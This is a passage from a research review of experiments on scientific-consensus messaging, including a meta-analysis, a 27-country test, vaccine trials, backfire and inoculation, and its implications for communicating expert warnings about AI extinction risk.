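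About a quarter of participants (26%) believed less in climate change, on average, as the imagined agreement rose. The step from 97% to 99% lowered belief for 54%, but a two-point step should raise the average person's belief by only half a point, and careless slider movements would lower about half of all answers anyway. The 26% is harder to dismiss because it draws on all five levels of agreement.

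In 2019, van der Linden and colleagues noted that accounting for people's trust in scientists made no meaningful difference to the gateway model. Orchinik and colleagues likewise found that prior trust in university scientists did not predict who would respond to higher agreement. The inferences people drew about climate scientists from the agreement itself predicted their responses better, though they explained only about 12% of the variation.

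The most useful part of the study is a direct attempt to change what people thought of the scientists. A randomly chosen group of 837 participants first read a paragraph about the long history of climate science that did not discuss how likely human-caused climate change was. At the same level of imagined agreement, their belief in human-caused climate change was about 2.4 points higher than the control group's, and they rated the majority's skill about 2 points higher. A paragraph about how scientific institutions limit bias had no clear effect on belief. Information about scientists' expertise therefore seems able to increase belief beyond the effect of the percentage who agree, although the history paragraph may have directly persuaded some readers that humans cause climate change.

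### Where the assumptions may fail for AI

The gateway model depends on accurate messages raising perceived consensus. They do so for climate change because most people underestimate the 97% figure. The nearest equivalent from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is the 58% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Whether hearing this figure raises or lowers people's estimates depends on what they thought before. In Kerr and Wilson's experiment, telling people a figure of 63% lowered their estimates of agreement among climate scientists by 11 points but left their estimates for food scientists at 64%. People who think nearly all AI experts fear extinction would lower their estimates on hearing the 58% figure.

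The link from perceived consensus to worry is also less certain for AI than for climate change. The climate message states the same claim that researchers then ask people about, so accepting the message means moving towards the claim. A message about AI reports how many experts see at least a certain chance of disaster. Someone who had feared a 30% chance of extinction could accept a message about a 5% chance and become less worried.

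People who worry about AI might favour different measures, such as licences for large models, a pause, or faster domestic development so that a rival country doesn't get there first. Unlike the 97% message, however, the 2023 statement says that reducing the risk "should be a global priority". Readers could adopt that view on the signers' authority without first changing their beliefs about extinction, which would make the chain shorter than the one in the model.

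Orchinik and colleagues' account depends on readers treating agreement as a sign of skill. In their study, skill meant being able to tell whether climate change is happening now. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction, and knowing how to build an AI system is different from being able to foresee its effects, though readers may not make that distinction. Experts who have read the same few arguments could also agree without checking anything independently. Suspicions of bias are also hard to predict. When the head of an AI company signs a warning about AI, some readers may see it as an admission against the company's interest, while others may see it as an advertisement for how powerful its products are.

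## How much consensus messages change beliefs, policy support and behaviour

A single consensus message usually has a large effect on people's perception of what experts think and a small effect on their own beliefs. This is well established for climate change and genetically modified food. There is far less evidence that such messages change which policies people support, though in one Czech trial a message about doctors' views led more people to get vaccinated.

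### Forty-three experiments combined

The meta-analysis *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) averaged the results of 43 randomized experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Of these experiments, 33 concerned climate change, eight genetically modified food and two vaccination. The researchers preregistered the analysis, publishing their plan in advance, which left them less room to pick whichever method gave the most striking result. On average, one exposure to a consensus message raised perceived consensus by *g* = 0.55 and belief in the scientific claim by *g* = 0.12.

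If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a consensus message gave a higher estimate of expert agreement than about 71% of the control group and held a stronger belief than about 55% of it, where 50% would mean no effect. If estimates of expert agreement have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, as in Cook and colleagues' data, the message raised them by about 12 points. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one, it raised belief by about an eighth of a point.

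The small effect on belief is more predictable than the effect on perceived consensus. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues expect the true effect in a new experiment to lie between 0.04 and 0.20 for belief, and between −0.22 and 1.32 for perceived consensus. They found no good explanation for why effects on perceived consensus varied so much. Experiments that raised perceived consensus more also tended to change belief more (*r* = 0.56), as the gateway belief model predicts. But Van Stekelenburg and colleagues did not pool the indirect effects, because they shared statisticians' doubts about how single studies calculate them.

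Both averages may be somewhat too high. In the preregistered experiments alone, the effect was 0.36 on perceived consensus and 0.08 on belief, and the effect on belief is not clearly different from zero. Five other experiments left out participants who failed a check on what the message said, which tends to remove the people it influenced least. Without those five, the effect on perceived consensus falls from 0.55 to 0.44, while the effect on belief hardly changes.

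If three in ten people heard of a statement and responded as these participants did, the public's average belief would rise by only 0.036 of a standard deviation. Pollsters would need to survey about 12,000 people before the statement and another 12,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

The meta-analysis also excluded messages that gave a percentage of agreement below 82%, so none of its experiments tested a message like "58% of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster". Van Stekelenburg and colleagues accepted messages that only mentioned a large number of scientists, such as a report by 300 experts. Those are closer to the 2023 AI statement, but the analysis gives no separate result for them.

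### The same message in 27 countries

Nearly all the pooled experiments took place in the United States or a few other rich countries. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested the climate message on 10,527 people on six continents. The researchers recruited mostly through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the samples don't represent the countries' populations. About 68% of participants had a university degree and 82% lived in urban areas. Sample sizes also varied widely, with 634 people in Germany and nine in Lebanon.

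Participants first guessed what share of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and what share agree that it is a crisis. Chance then decided which of three messages they saw:

- "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening."
- The same sentence, followed by the information that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change constitutes a crisis.
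- A statement that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

The dentists' message was the control. It contained the same number, so any difference between the groups could not come from reading "97%" alone. Everyone then read about a forthcoming science-fiction film as a distraction before answering the remaining questions.

Compared with the control group, people who saw the first message gave higher estimates of scientific agreement (*d* = 0.47). They believed slightly more strongly that climate change is happening (0.06) and that humans cause it (0.10), and were perhaps slightly more worried (0.05). The difference in support for public action was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.08).

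Većkalov and colleagues also calculated how much better each result fitted a small positive effect than no effect. The answers on human causation were 468 times more probable if the message had an effect, and the answers on worry were five times more probable. The answers on support were about 1.6 times more probable if the message had no effect, which is only weak evidence against one. So the message may have raised support a little, but hardly by enough to matter. The larger American experiment on the gateway belief model found an effect on support of 0.09, which isn't far above the top of this range.

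Even these small effects may be larger than a news report would produce. Većkalov and colleagues point out that asking people to guess first makes the true figure more striking. Newspaper readers rarely guess before they see the number.

The sentence about a crisis is the closest in this research to a warning about AI, because it reports how serious experts judge a danger to be. It raised people's estimates of how many scientists see a crisis (*d* = 0.23). But people who read it were no more convinced that there is a crisis, no more worried and no more in favour of action than people who had read only the first sentence. All three differences were within 0.02 of zero.

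One likely reason is that participants' beliefs were already close to accurate. Before seeing any message, they guessed on average that about 84% of climate scientists see a crisis, only four points too low. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade, since it lets readers infer that one scientist in eight disagrees. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, the AI surveys are unlikely to persuade people either, since agreement on most questions about extinction is far below 88%.

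### From belief to policy

To measure support for public action, the 27-country experiment asked whether society should do more or less to reduce climate change. The question mentioned no tax, ban or cost, so it was easy to answer "more", but the message still made almost no difference. According to Većkalov and colleagues, an earlier meta-analysis of many kinds of climate messages also found no effect on support for public action. There is also less evidence about policy than about belief. For example, Rode (2022) noted that most studies of whether consensus messages provoke reactance (resistance to feeling pressured) had not reported effects on attitudes such as policy support.

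Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, told people what scientists thought about policy as well as about the facts. They surveyed 1,300 American adults in April 2013 and showed a randomly chosen third the results of a survey of US climate scientists. In that survey, 94% agreed that global warming was under way and 88% that human activities were accelerating it. Only 9% thought the science was uncertain enough that there was "no need for immediate policy decisions". The control group, which read nothing, guessed on average that 32% of scientists held this view.

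Compared with the control group, people who had read the figures gave a probability 5.9 points higher that warming was under way and 5.1 points higher that humans were accelerating it. Their view of whether policy could wait differed by only 0.8 of a point. Participants could also promise part of a possible $50 prize to a charity that promotes energy efficiency. The overall average was $8.72, and those who had read the figures offered 78 cents more than the control group. Chance could explain the differences in both policy views and donations.

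The experiment found no effect on policy views, but this is weaker evidence of a gap between belief and policy than it looks. The standard error on the policy question was two points, so the true effect could have been a shift of almost five points towards immediate action, nearly as large as the effects on belief. The 27-country experiment had several times as many people and is much stronger evidence that the effect on policy views is close to zero.

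Deryugina and Shurchkov suggest that people look to climate scientists for facts but not for policy advice, which also depends on costs and ethics. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues suggest that a new belief may take time to affect a person's other views. Deryugina and Shurchkov found no sign of such a delay when they questioned 747 of their participants again six months later. Policy views and donations were still about the same in both groups, but the smaller sample made these estimates even less precise than the first ones.

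Another third of the participants read a vaguer passage, which described a "strong scientific consensus" and an "overwhelming majority" of scientists in agreement but gave no numbers. Their beliefs were within a point of the control group's. The AI statement gives no percentage either, but unlike the vague passage, it includes names.

People can still distrust a message that gives exact figures, however. Of those who read the exact figures, 65% doubted that they represented all scientists who know about climate change. Most of the doubters objected that the survey covered only US scientists who had published in top journals. A message based on the AI Impacts survey would invite the same objection, and the objection would be more justified because only 15% of AI authors responded.

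### Agreement among economists and nuclear scientists

Economists often agree on questions closer to policy than the causes of global warming. In *Economists and public opinion*, Johnston and Ballard (2016) told Americans how economists' opinions divided on five economic issues, and found small to moderate changes in people's own opinions. The changes were smaller on symbolic issues than on technical ones, and larger when Johnston and Ballard attributed the consensus to ordinary people rather than to economists.

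*Inducing Feelings of Ignorance Makes People More Receptive to Expert (economist) Opinion* (Meyers, 2019) repeated part of this study with 204 Americans. Participants rated a statement that trade with China makes most Americans better off, saw how either professional economists or the general public had reportedly answered, and then rated it again. Agreement rose by about the same amount in both groups. No group rated the statement twice without seeing other people's answers, so part of the rise could come from answering twice, but that doesn't affect the comparison between economists and the public.

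Some of the effect of a consensus message may therefore come from learning that most people in a group agree, whoever they are. Few climate experiments can detect this, because their control groups usually see no climate message. If the same is true of AI policy, a list of famous researchers who endorse a proposal may increase support for it little more than a poll showing that the public likes it.

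Meyers thought that people gave economists no extra weight because they overestimated their own knowledge. In later experiments, participants first tried to explain in detail how something works, which tends to show people how little they understand it. They then moved further towards economists' views than towards the public's. People may already feel ignorant about how AI systems work, and if so they may defer to experts more readily than they do on trade. This is a guess, because none of these experiments covered AI.

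On nuclear power, as on AI risk, only a moderate majority of scientists hold the view in question. In one survey, 65% of American scientists favoured building more nuclear plants. Researchers showed this figure to some of 1,634 Americans and told the others what share of Democrats or Republicans favoured nuclear power. Estimates of scientists' support rose about nine points more among those who saw the scientists' figure. Learning of a 65% majority can evidently raise perceived consensus when people had expected a smaller one.

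The results on attitudes are hard to draw conclusions from. A larger rise in people's estimates was correlated with more favourable views of nuclear power in one analysis and less favourable views in another. Every participant saw some group's figure, so there was no untreated group against which to measure the effect of the scientists' figure on opinions.

### Doctors' views and vaccination

The strongest evidence that a consensus message can change behaviour comes from the Czech Republic. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) began with a survey of doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, to which all Czech doctors must belong. Of the 9,650 who replied (24% of those contacted), 89% trusted the approved vaccines, and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. The low response rate could have made these figures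 misleading, but official data later showed that 88% of Czech doctors did get vaccinated.

The public had a very different impression. Adults in a broadly representative sample of 2,101 guessed, on average, that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines and 57% wanted to be vaccinated themselves. The most common guess for both was 50%. On 15 March 2021, Bartoš and colleagues showed a randomly chosen half of the sample three charts of the doctors' answers, then followed both halves until the end of November.

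Few people could get a vaccine in March, but every adult could by July. The share with at least one dose was then about four percentage points higher among people who had seen the charts, and the gap lasted through November. Bartoš and colleagues estimated it at 3.5 or 4.4 points, depending on which initial differences between the groups they adjusted for. Judging by their *p*-values, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to seven points. Since 70–75% of the control group had a dose by then, the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by 13–16%.

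People might have said they were vaccinated to please the researchers, so Bartoš and colleagues had a different survey company ask the same panel. Only two people who had reported a vaccination in the main survey told the second company they were unvaccinated, and one of them had seen the charts while the other had not. People who had seen the charts were also as able as the others to give details from their official vaccination certificates.

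Several conditions helped the message work. People underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines by almost 30 points, compared with 12 points for the climate consensus in the 27-country experiment. Many people rely on doctors for advice about vaccines, and Czech trust in doctors is about average among 29 countries. The doctors reported what they would do themselves, which made it clear what people should do. Vaccination was free and needed no one else's cooperation, and people saw the charts before most of them had been able to get vaccinated.

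The charts probably did more than correct people's estimates of doctors' views. Two weeks later, people who had seen them gave estimates only five or six points higher than the control group's. If the rise in vaccination had come entirely through those estimates, each extra point of perceived consensus would have had to raise vaccination by about 0.7 points, a far stronger link than the climate experiments found between perceived consensus and belief. The charts also showed that 95% of doctors would recommend the vaccine to patients, and some people may simply have followed that recommendation.

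Someone who becomes convinced that AI could cause extinction has no comparable step to take, because any remedy depends on governments and companies. A statement about AI therefore has to work through policy support, where the evidence that consensus messages work is weakest.

### Why the Polish results differ

*Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception* (Czarnek and Kossowska, 2024) found that consensus messages about COVID-19 vaccines raised perceived consensus but had no other reliable effect. In December 2021, the researchers told some Polish adults that 97% of medical scientists believe COVID-19 vaccines are safe. Perceived consensus rose by nine or ten points more than in a control group. Of 12 comparisons of worry, belief and policy support, ten showed no significant difference, and the other two followed no consistent pattern. In a second experiment,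 with 1,051 people in June 2022, the message also covered the vaccines' effectiveness, and again there was no significant effect on attitudes or on intentions to get vaccinated.

The Polish experiments came much later in the pandemic, when vaccines had been freely available for months. Nearly half the population was still unvaccinated, and most of those people had presumably made up their minds. In June 2022, unvaccinated participants rated their intention to get a first dose at 1.55 on average, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Participants also began with more accurate estimates of the consensus than those in the Czech trial (74% in the first experiment and 67% in the second), so there was less to correct.

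The two countries' results conflict less than they seem to, because Czarnek and Kossowska measured average attitudes rather than vaccinations. If 4% of people had moved up one point on the five-point scale of policy support, the average would have risen by 0.04, which is too little for the first experiment to distinguish from zero. The experiment does make a broad shift in attitudes unlikely, since any average effect on policy support soon after the message was probably smaller than 0.1 points.

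An earlier American experiment gave a much more hopeful result. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports that messages about medical scientists' agreement raised support for vaccines by *d* = 0.44. But the control group had only 43 people, so its average was uncertain and the true effect could have been close to zero. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* reports that a message stating 97% agreement about medicinal cannabis raised estimates of scientific agreement by about six points. According to Czarnek and Kossowska's description of that study, the message did not change the attitudes it was meant to influence.

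### How long the effects last

The effect of consensus messages on perceived consensus fades gradually. In the first Polish experiment, it fell from between nine and ten points to about six after a week. The Czech charts corrected errors of about 30 points, but two weeks later their effect was only five or six points. Nobody measured the Czech participants' estimates right after they saw the charts, so it is unclear how much of the correction they forgot and how much they never accepted.

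Deryugina and Shurchkov ran the longest of these follow-ups on beliefs about climate change. After six months, people who had read the scientists' figures still put the probability that warming was under way 3.3 points higher than the control group did, and the probability that humans were accelerating it 2.5 points higher. These differences are about half the original effect, and with so few participants left, chance could explain both. Deryugina and Shurchkov calculated that confirming the first difference would take about 2,600 people and confirming the second about 5,200.

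The lasting difference in Czech vaccination doesn't necessarily mean that people's beliefs stayed changed, because someone who gets vaccinated in June is still vaccinated in November, even if they have forgotten the charts. It does show that the control group did not catch up, despite government campaigns, tighter rules for unvaccinated people and a severe wave of infections. Better evidence of a lasting change of mind is that in September and November, people who had seen the charts were still about four percentage points more likely to want a booster.

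Repeating a message might prevent some of the fading, but each repetition would probably help less. Većkalov and colleagues found that the 97% message raised perceived consensus less among people who already knew it. Warnings about AI extinction have appeared regularly since 2023, so many readers may learn nothing new about what experts think from another statement.

The table gives standardized effects (*d* or *g*) or percentage points, whichever the researchers reported. Dashes mark outcomes with no usable result.

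| Topic and study | Sample | Perceived consensus | Belief | Policy support | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, modified food, vaccines: van Stekelenburg and colleagues | 43 experiments, about 34,000 people | 0.55 | 0.12 | — | — |
| Climate: Većkalov and colleagues | 10,527 people in 27 countries | 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.02, possibly zero | — |
| Climate: Deryugina and Shurchkov | 1,300 Americans | — | 5 to 6 points | No clear effect | No clear effect on donations |
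| COVID-19 vaccines: Bartoš and colleagues | 2,101 Czech adults | 5 to 6 points after two weeks | — | — | 3.5 to 4.4 points more vaccinated |
| COVID-19 vaccines: Czarnek and Kossowska | 612 and 1,051 Polish adults | 9 to 10 points in the first experiment | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect on intentions |
| Vaccines: *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* | 206 people | 0.60 | 0.55 against a vaccine–autism link | 0.44, very uncertain | — |
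| Economic policy: Johnston and Ballard | Americans, on five issues | — | — | Small to moderate, larger for ordinary people's views than for economists' | — |
| Nuclear power | 1,634 Americans | About 9 points more than for party figures | — | — | — |

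## Backfire, polarization and competing claims about what scientists think

Consensus messages have small average effects, mostly in the intended direction. Some groups could still move the other way, and some researchers have warned that telling sceptics what scientists think will only harden their opposition. They call this "backfire" or "polarization", but each term can refer to quite different results.

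Suppose that half of a population are believers, whose average belief in a claim is 70 out of 100, and half are doubters, whose average is 40. A message could change their beliefs in any of these ways (the numbers are invented):

| Result | Believers | Doubters | Whole population | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reversal | 70 to 69 | 40 to 34 | 55 to 51.5 | 30 to 35 |
| Reversal within one group | 70 to 76 | 40 to 38 | 55 to 57 | 30 to 38 |
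| Unequal movement in the same direction | 70 to 76 | 40 to 42 | 55 to 59 | 30 to 34 |

The gap widens in every row, so a report that a message polarized opinion could describe any of them. Unequal movement still brings everyone closer to the claim. A reversal among doubters can do harm if a law needs their votes, but only with an average reversal would the campaigner have done better, across the whole population, to say nothing.

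### How distrust can reverse a belief

*Rational Irrationality* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2016) reported that a message about scientific consensus backfired in one group. The researchers surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians online in early 2013. Randomly chosen participants in each country read a short text with a graphic explaining that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The researchers measured political outlook by asking how strongly people supported unregulated free markets.

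Average perceived consensus was 57% without the message and 91% with it, and the message also raised overall acceptance of human-caused warming. In Australia, acceptance rose most among supporters of free markets. In the United States, the strongest free-market supporters who had read the message accepted human-caused warming less, and trusted climate scientists less, than equally strong supporters who had not. According to the paper's abstract, perceived consensus also fell in this group, but according to its results section, it rose by about the same amount for Americans of every outlook. If the results section is right, the message convinced these supporters that more scientists agree on human-caused warming but made them less likely to accept it themselves.

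The statistical evidence for the reversal is weak. Outlook had a large effect on acceptance of warming, while the message had a very small one. People of different outlooks responded differently in the two countries, but this difference was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.06 for acceptance, and 0.04 for the share of climate trends that people attributed to humans). Cook and Lewandowsky attribute the reversal to a small number of conservatives.

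Their explanation for it is more interesting. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, says that confidence in a claim should rise if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In one of their examples, someone gives a claim a 40% chance and then sees evidence that would appear 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The new probability is

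(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73.

Anyone who accepts the 80% and 20% figures should become more confident, whatever probability they started with. On this simple account, two people can't rationally move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence.

They can do so if they are also unsure whether to trust the source. Cook and Lewandowsky built a model that includes trust in climate scientists, and looked for the probabilities that best reproduced their participants' answers. For the most extreme American supporter of free markets, the model starts with an 18% chance that humans are causing warming and a 28% chance that climate scientists deserve trust. Combining these gives four possibilities:

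| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of a consensus in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is not human-caused, scientists are untrustworthy | 59.6% | 83.8% | 50.0% |
| Warming is human-caused, scientists are untrustworthy | 12.8% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Warming is not human-caused, scientists are trustworthy | 22.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Warming is human-caused, scientists are trustworthy | 4.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% |

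The products add up to 54.6%. Once this person learns that there is a consensus, the probability that humans are causing warming is the share of that total in the second and fourth rows:

(0.6 + 3.7) / 54.6 ≈ 0.08.

Confidence in human-caused warming falls from 18% to 8%, and trust in the scientists, by the same method, falls from 28% to 7%. A strong opponent of free markets starts out almost certain of both and becomes slightly more certain.

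This reversal requires more than ordinary distrust: people must suspect that agreement among untrustworthy scientists is itself a sign that the claim is false. In the first two rows, untrustworthy scientists are about 19 times as likely to agree on human-caused warming if it is false as if it is true. If they would instead agree 83.8% of the time either way, because they always follow the crowd, the same calculation raises confidence from 18% to 22%. In the model's estimates for Australia, even untrustworthy scientists are more likely to agree if the claim is true, so the message raises belief at every outlook.

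Cook and Lewandowsky interpret the 83.8% as an expectation that scientists would collude or fall into groupthink, but they never asked participants about this. Their model shows that a reversal can follow from consistent reasoning, but not that these participants reasoned that way.

### Party loyalty and reactance

Party loyalty can also prevent a consensus message from changing beliefs, without making it backfire. In *Do partisanship and politicization undermine the impact of a scientific consensus message* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2018), a message about scientists' agreement on climate change raised perceived consensus among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Higher perceived consensus was associated with stronger belief in human-caused climate change in every group except well-informed Republicans, who apparently learned what scientists think but kept their own opinion. The message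 also lost its effect when people read it alongside a claim that politics influences scientific work, so opponents can weaken a consensus message without disputing the percentage of scientists who agree.

Other researchers have looked for signs of reactance, such as anger and counterarguing. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) review the dispute in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*. Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski (2019) found that a consensus message increased reactance among people who doubted climate change, particularly Republicans and independents. In those groups, the message was also linked, through reactance, to lower support for climate policy.

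As in the gateway belief model, this indirect effect is only part of the total effect. Rode and colleagues point out that the total effect on policy support in Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski's experiment is unknown, so the result doesn't show that the message left sceptics less supportive than they would have been without it.

Van der Linden, Maibach and Leiserowitz replied with data from their larger test of the gateway model. They found no increase in reactance among Republicans, conservatives or people who dismissed climate change. Doubters were more likely than others to call the 97% message manipulative, but this was also true in the control group, so their suspicion predated the experiment. Chinn and Hart (2021) then used procedures from both sides and found more reactance among people who saw a consensus message, mainly because of Republicans. Van der Linden and his co-authors answered that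 the difference between the parties was small.

The two sides disagree mostly about feelings. To address the separate question of whether those feelings change anyone's views, Rode and colleagues combined 20 American samples totalling 19,200 people. Consensus messages moved climate attitudes towards the scientific view by *g* = 0.11 among liberals, 0.08 among moderates and 0.06 among conservatives. Chance could explain the difference between liberals and conservatives. The 95% confidence interval for conservatives runs from −0.003 to 0.13, so any average shift away from the scientific view among them was probably very small.

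Conservatives may still have resisted the messages somewhat, but the messages barely changed liberals' views either. If consensus messages were especially likely to provoke reactance, conservatives should respond worse to them than to other climate messages. Rode and colleagues found no significant difference between conservatives' responses to the two kinds of message. The other messages had an effect of about 0.08 on both liberals and conservatives.

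This analysis uses only data from 2019 or earlier, and its 20 samples are too few to detect a modest difference between groups. Averages for all conservatives could also hide a reversal among a much smaller group, such as the most committed free-market supporters in Cook and Lewandowsky's sample. Still, more recent work has not strengthened the case for backfire. Logemann and colleagues note that neither meta-analyses nor very large experiments, including the 27-country test, have found it.

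Consensus messages may raise Republicans' estimates of scientific agreement more than Democrats', because Republicans start from lower estimates. In the 2017 experiment by van der Linden and colleagues, the 97% message raised estimates by 23 points among Republicans and 16 among Democrats. Overall, in the climate studies, consensus messages have not backfired on average, backfire within a group is rare and hard to replicate, and people on both sides of politics usually move a little in the same direction.

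### When people hear from both sides

Disagreement about what experts think is a more common problem for consensus messages than backfire. Experimenters usually show people only one message, whereas a newspaper reader may find a rebuttal in the same article. Kerr and Wilson list studies in which perceived consensus fell after people read sceptical organisations' claims, saw news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space, or watched a video alleging a climate conspiracy.

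According to Logemann and colleagues, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that Americans supported environmental policies less when information suggested that 80% of scientists agreed than when it suggested 98%. This suggests that opponents can reduce support for a policy by drawing attention to a dissenting minority of one in five. A message reporting 80% agreement could still be better than no message, since participants in Cook and Lewandowsky's control group put agreement among climate scientists below 60% on average.

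The 2017 experiment by van der Linden and colleagues tested how people respond to a consensus message followed by a direct challenge to it, the text of the Oregon petition. The table shows the average change in perceived consensus, in percentage points, for each of the six groups.

| What people saw | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 1.9 |
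| The 97% message | 19.7 | 15.8 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| The petition | −9.0 | −9.1 | −8.5 | −9.0 |
| The 97% message, then the petition | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −8.0 |
| The 97% message, a general warning, then the petition | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| The 97% message, a general and a detailed warning, then the petition | 12.7 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 10.8 |

People who saw both the message and the petition hardly changed their estimates, though they would have raised them by about 11 points if the two effects had simply added up. The petition therefore lowered estimates by about 20 points when it followed the 97% message, compared with 9 points when people saw it alone. Perhaps people who meet two incompatible claims discard both and return to their original opinion. The petition also always came last, so it may have had more influence because it was fresher in people's minds.

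Republicans who saw only the petition lowered their estimates by 9 points, and those who saw both messages lowered theirs by 8 points. As van der Linden and colleagues argue, the 97% message did not make matters worse for Republicans, although it gave them almost no protection. Each group included only about 65 Republicans, so these figures are imprecise.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading argument and refuting it before they encounter it. The general warning said that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree, and it preserved about a third of the 97% message's effect. The detailed warning added facts about the petition, such as that some signatures were fraudulent and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. Together, the two warnings preserved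 about two-thirds of the effect, and Republicans benefited about as much as Democrats.

These conditions favour inoculation, because the researchers knew exactly which claim people were about to see and measured the result straight away. Cook and colleagues tested a more flexible approach, explaining a misleading technique without mentioning the misinformation that would follow. In one of their experiments, misinformation widened the political divide in acceptance of human-caused warming, perceived consensus and policy support, and inoculation prevented this. A campaigner who can't predict an opponent's next claim may still be able to prepare people for the kind of argument the opponent will use.

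### What doubt does to other beliefs

The 2017 paper focused on perceived consensus and reported little change in other beliefs. In 2025, Logemann and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, comparing people who saw only the petition with the control group. After adjusting for people's earlier answers, they found that the petition had lowered belief in climate change, worry about it and support for action. Average support for action was 5.24 on a seven-point scale in the petition group and 5.44 in the control group. Because the participants are the same, the result extends the 2017 experiment but does not replicate it.

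That drop of 0.20 is larger than the 0.08 gain from the 97% message in the larger test of the gateway model, even though the petition changed perceived consensus only about half as much. This is weak evidence that doubt is more powerful than agreement, because the two samples differed and the petition also urges the US government to reject limits on greenhouse gases. Some readers may have adopted that position without thinking about how many scientists agree.

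The statistical model fits this explanation. About a third of the petition's total effect on support was linked to perceived consensus, and the rest was not. The effect also did not follow the usual chain, since changes in perceived consensus in this sample went with changes in support for action but were not clearly related to changes in belief or worry.

The other experiment that Logemann and colleagues reanalysed had only 207 participants, all of whom had seen the 97% message. A week later, about half of them saw the petition. Those who saw it then estimated scientific agreement at 83% on average, compared with 90% for the rest, and were slightly less sure that climate change is happening. Differences in worry and support for action were too small to distinguish from chance.

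Van der Linden, one of the researchers, acknowledged in an interview that it is harder to predict which beliefs will change in response to misinformation than in response to a consensus message. He also noted that the samples did not represent the public and that the team had tested only one kind of misinformation (Dolan, 2025, *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*). Both samples leaned liberal, so the results are weak evidence of how a petition would affect a mostly conservative audience.

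### When scientists take a political side

Scientists can lose trust by entering party politics, even if nobody disputes their findings. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told a randomly chosen group of Americans about the endorsement and compared them with people who were not told.

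Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than other Trump supporters did. They were also less likely to request the journal's articles about vaccines when Zhang offered them, and they trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Among Biden supporters, trust rose only slightly, if at all. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

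This is a clear reversal within one group, but it concerns trust in the messenger, not belief in a scientific claim, and it came from an explicit choice between two candidates. A joint statement that names a danger without backing a party gives readers much less reason to see its signers as political opponents. The risk would be greater if the same experts signed a letter supporting a bill favoured by only one party, because readers could then judge them by the bill's sponsors.

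### How far AI risk meets these conditions

The political conditions for a backfire against messages about AI risk were weak in the most recent comparable polling. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life, but views on regulation differ*, the Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Accepting a message about AI risk therefore doesn't require supporters of either party to give up a view that sets them apart from the other, as accepting the climate message does for many Republicans.

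Equal levels of concern about AI in daily life don't show that the parties agree about extinction, because that concern may be about jobs or privacy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, at a time when a Republican was president. Partisanship may therefore influence which policies people accept more than whether they see a danger. The parties' levels of concern also need not stay equal. Van der Linden and colleagues describe how the American public became increasingly polarized over climate change even as scientists were close to unanimous.

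Distrust is a more plausible problem, because readers may see a warning from the heads of AI companies as advertising, or as a bid for rules that burden smaller rivals. Under the Bayesian calculation, this suspicion should usually weaken the message without reversing it, since a suspicious reader expects these executives to issue a warning whether or not the danger is real. The message would reverse only if the reader took the warning as evidence of safety. Someone might reason that people who truly feared extinction would stop building the technology, so a warning from people who carry on must be a sales pitch. Experiments on AI itself are needed to show how conservatives in particular respond to AI executives.

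Open disagreement among experts is the condition for failure that AI risk meets most fully. Climate sceptics had to add signers from other fields to enlarge their petition, whereas critics of AI warnings can cite a Turing Award winner who declined to sign, or the 2022 survey in which most computational linguists thought a nuclear-scale AI catastrophe implausible. A reader who sees the 2023 statement beside such evidence may keep roughly the same beliefs, as most people did after seeing both the 97% climate consensus message and the sceptics' petition.

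Inoculation is also harder to justify for AI risk than for climate change. Warning people about the Oregon petition was fair because the petition misrepresented what climate scientists think. But many AI researchers who doubt the extinction risk are relevant experts giving their honest opinion, so teaching the public to dismiss them as a disinformation effort would itself be misleading. Campaigners could fairly warn people about specific errors, such as the claim that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction. They could also report the disagreement themselves, which would leave opponents with less to reveal but make the original message less impressive.

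## Experiments with warnings about AI

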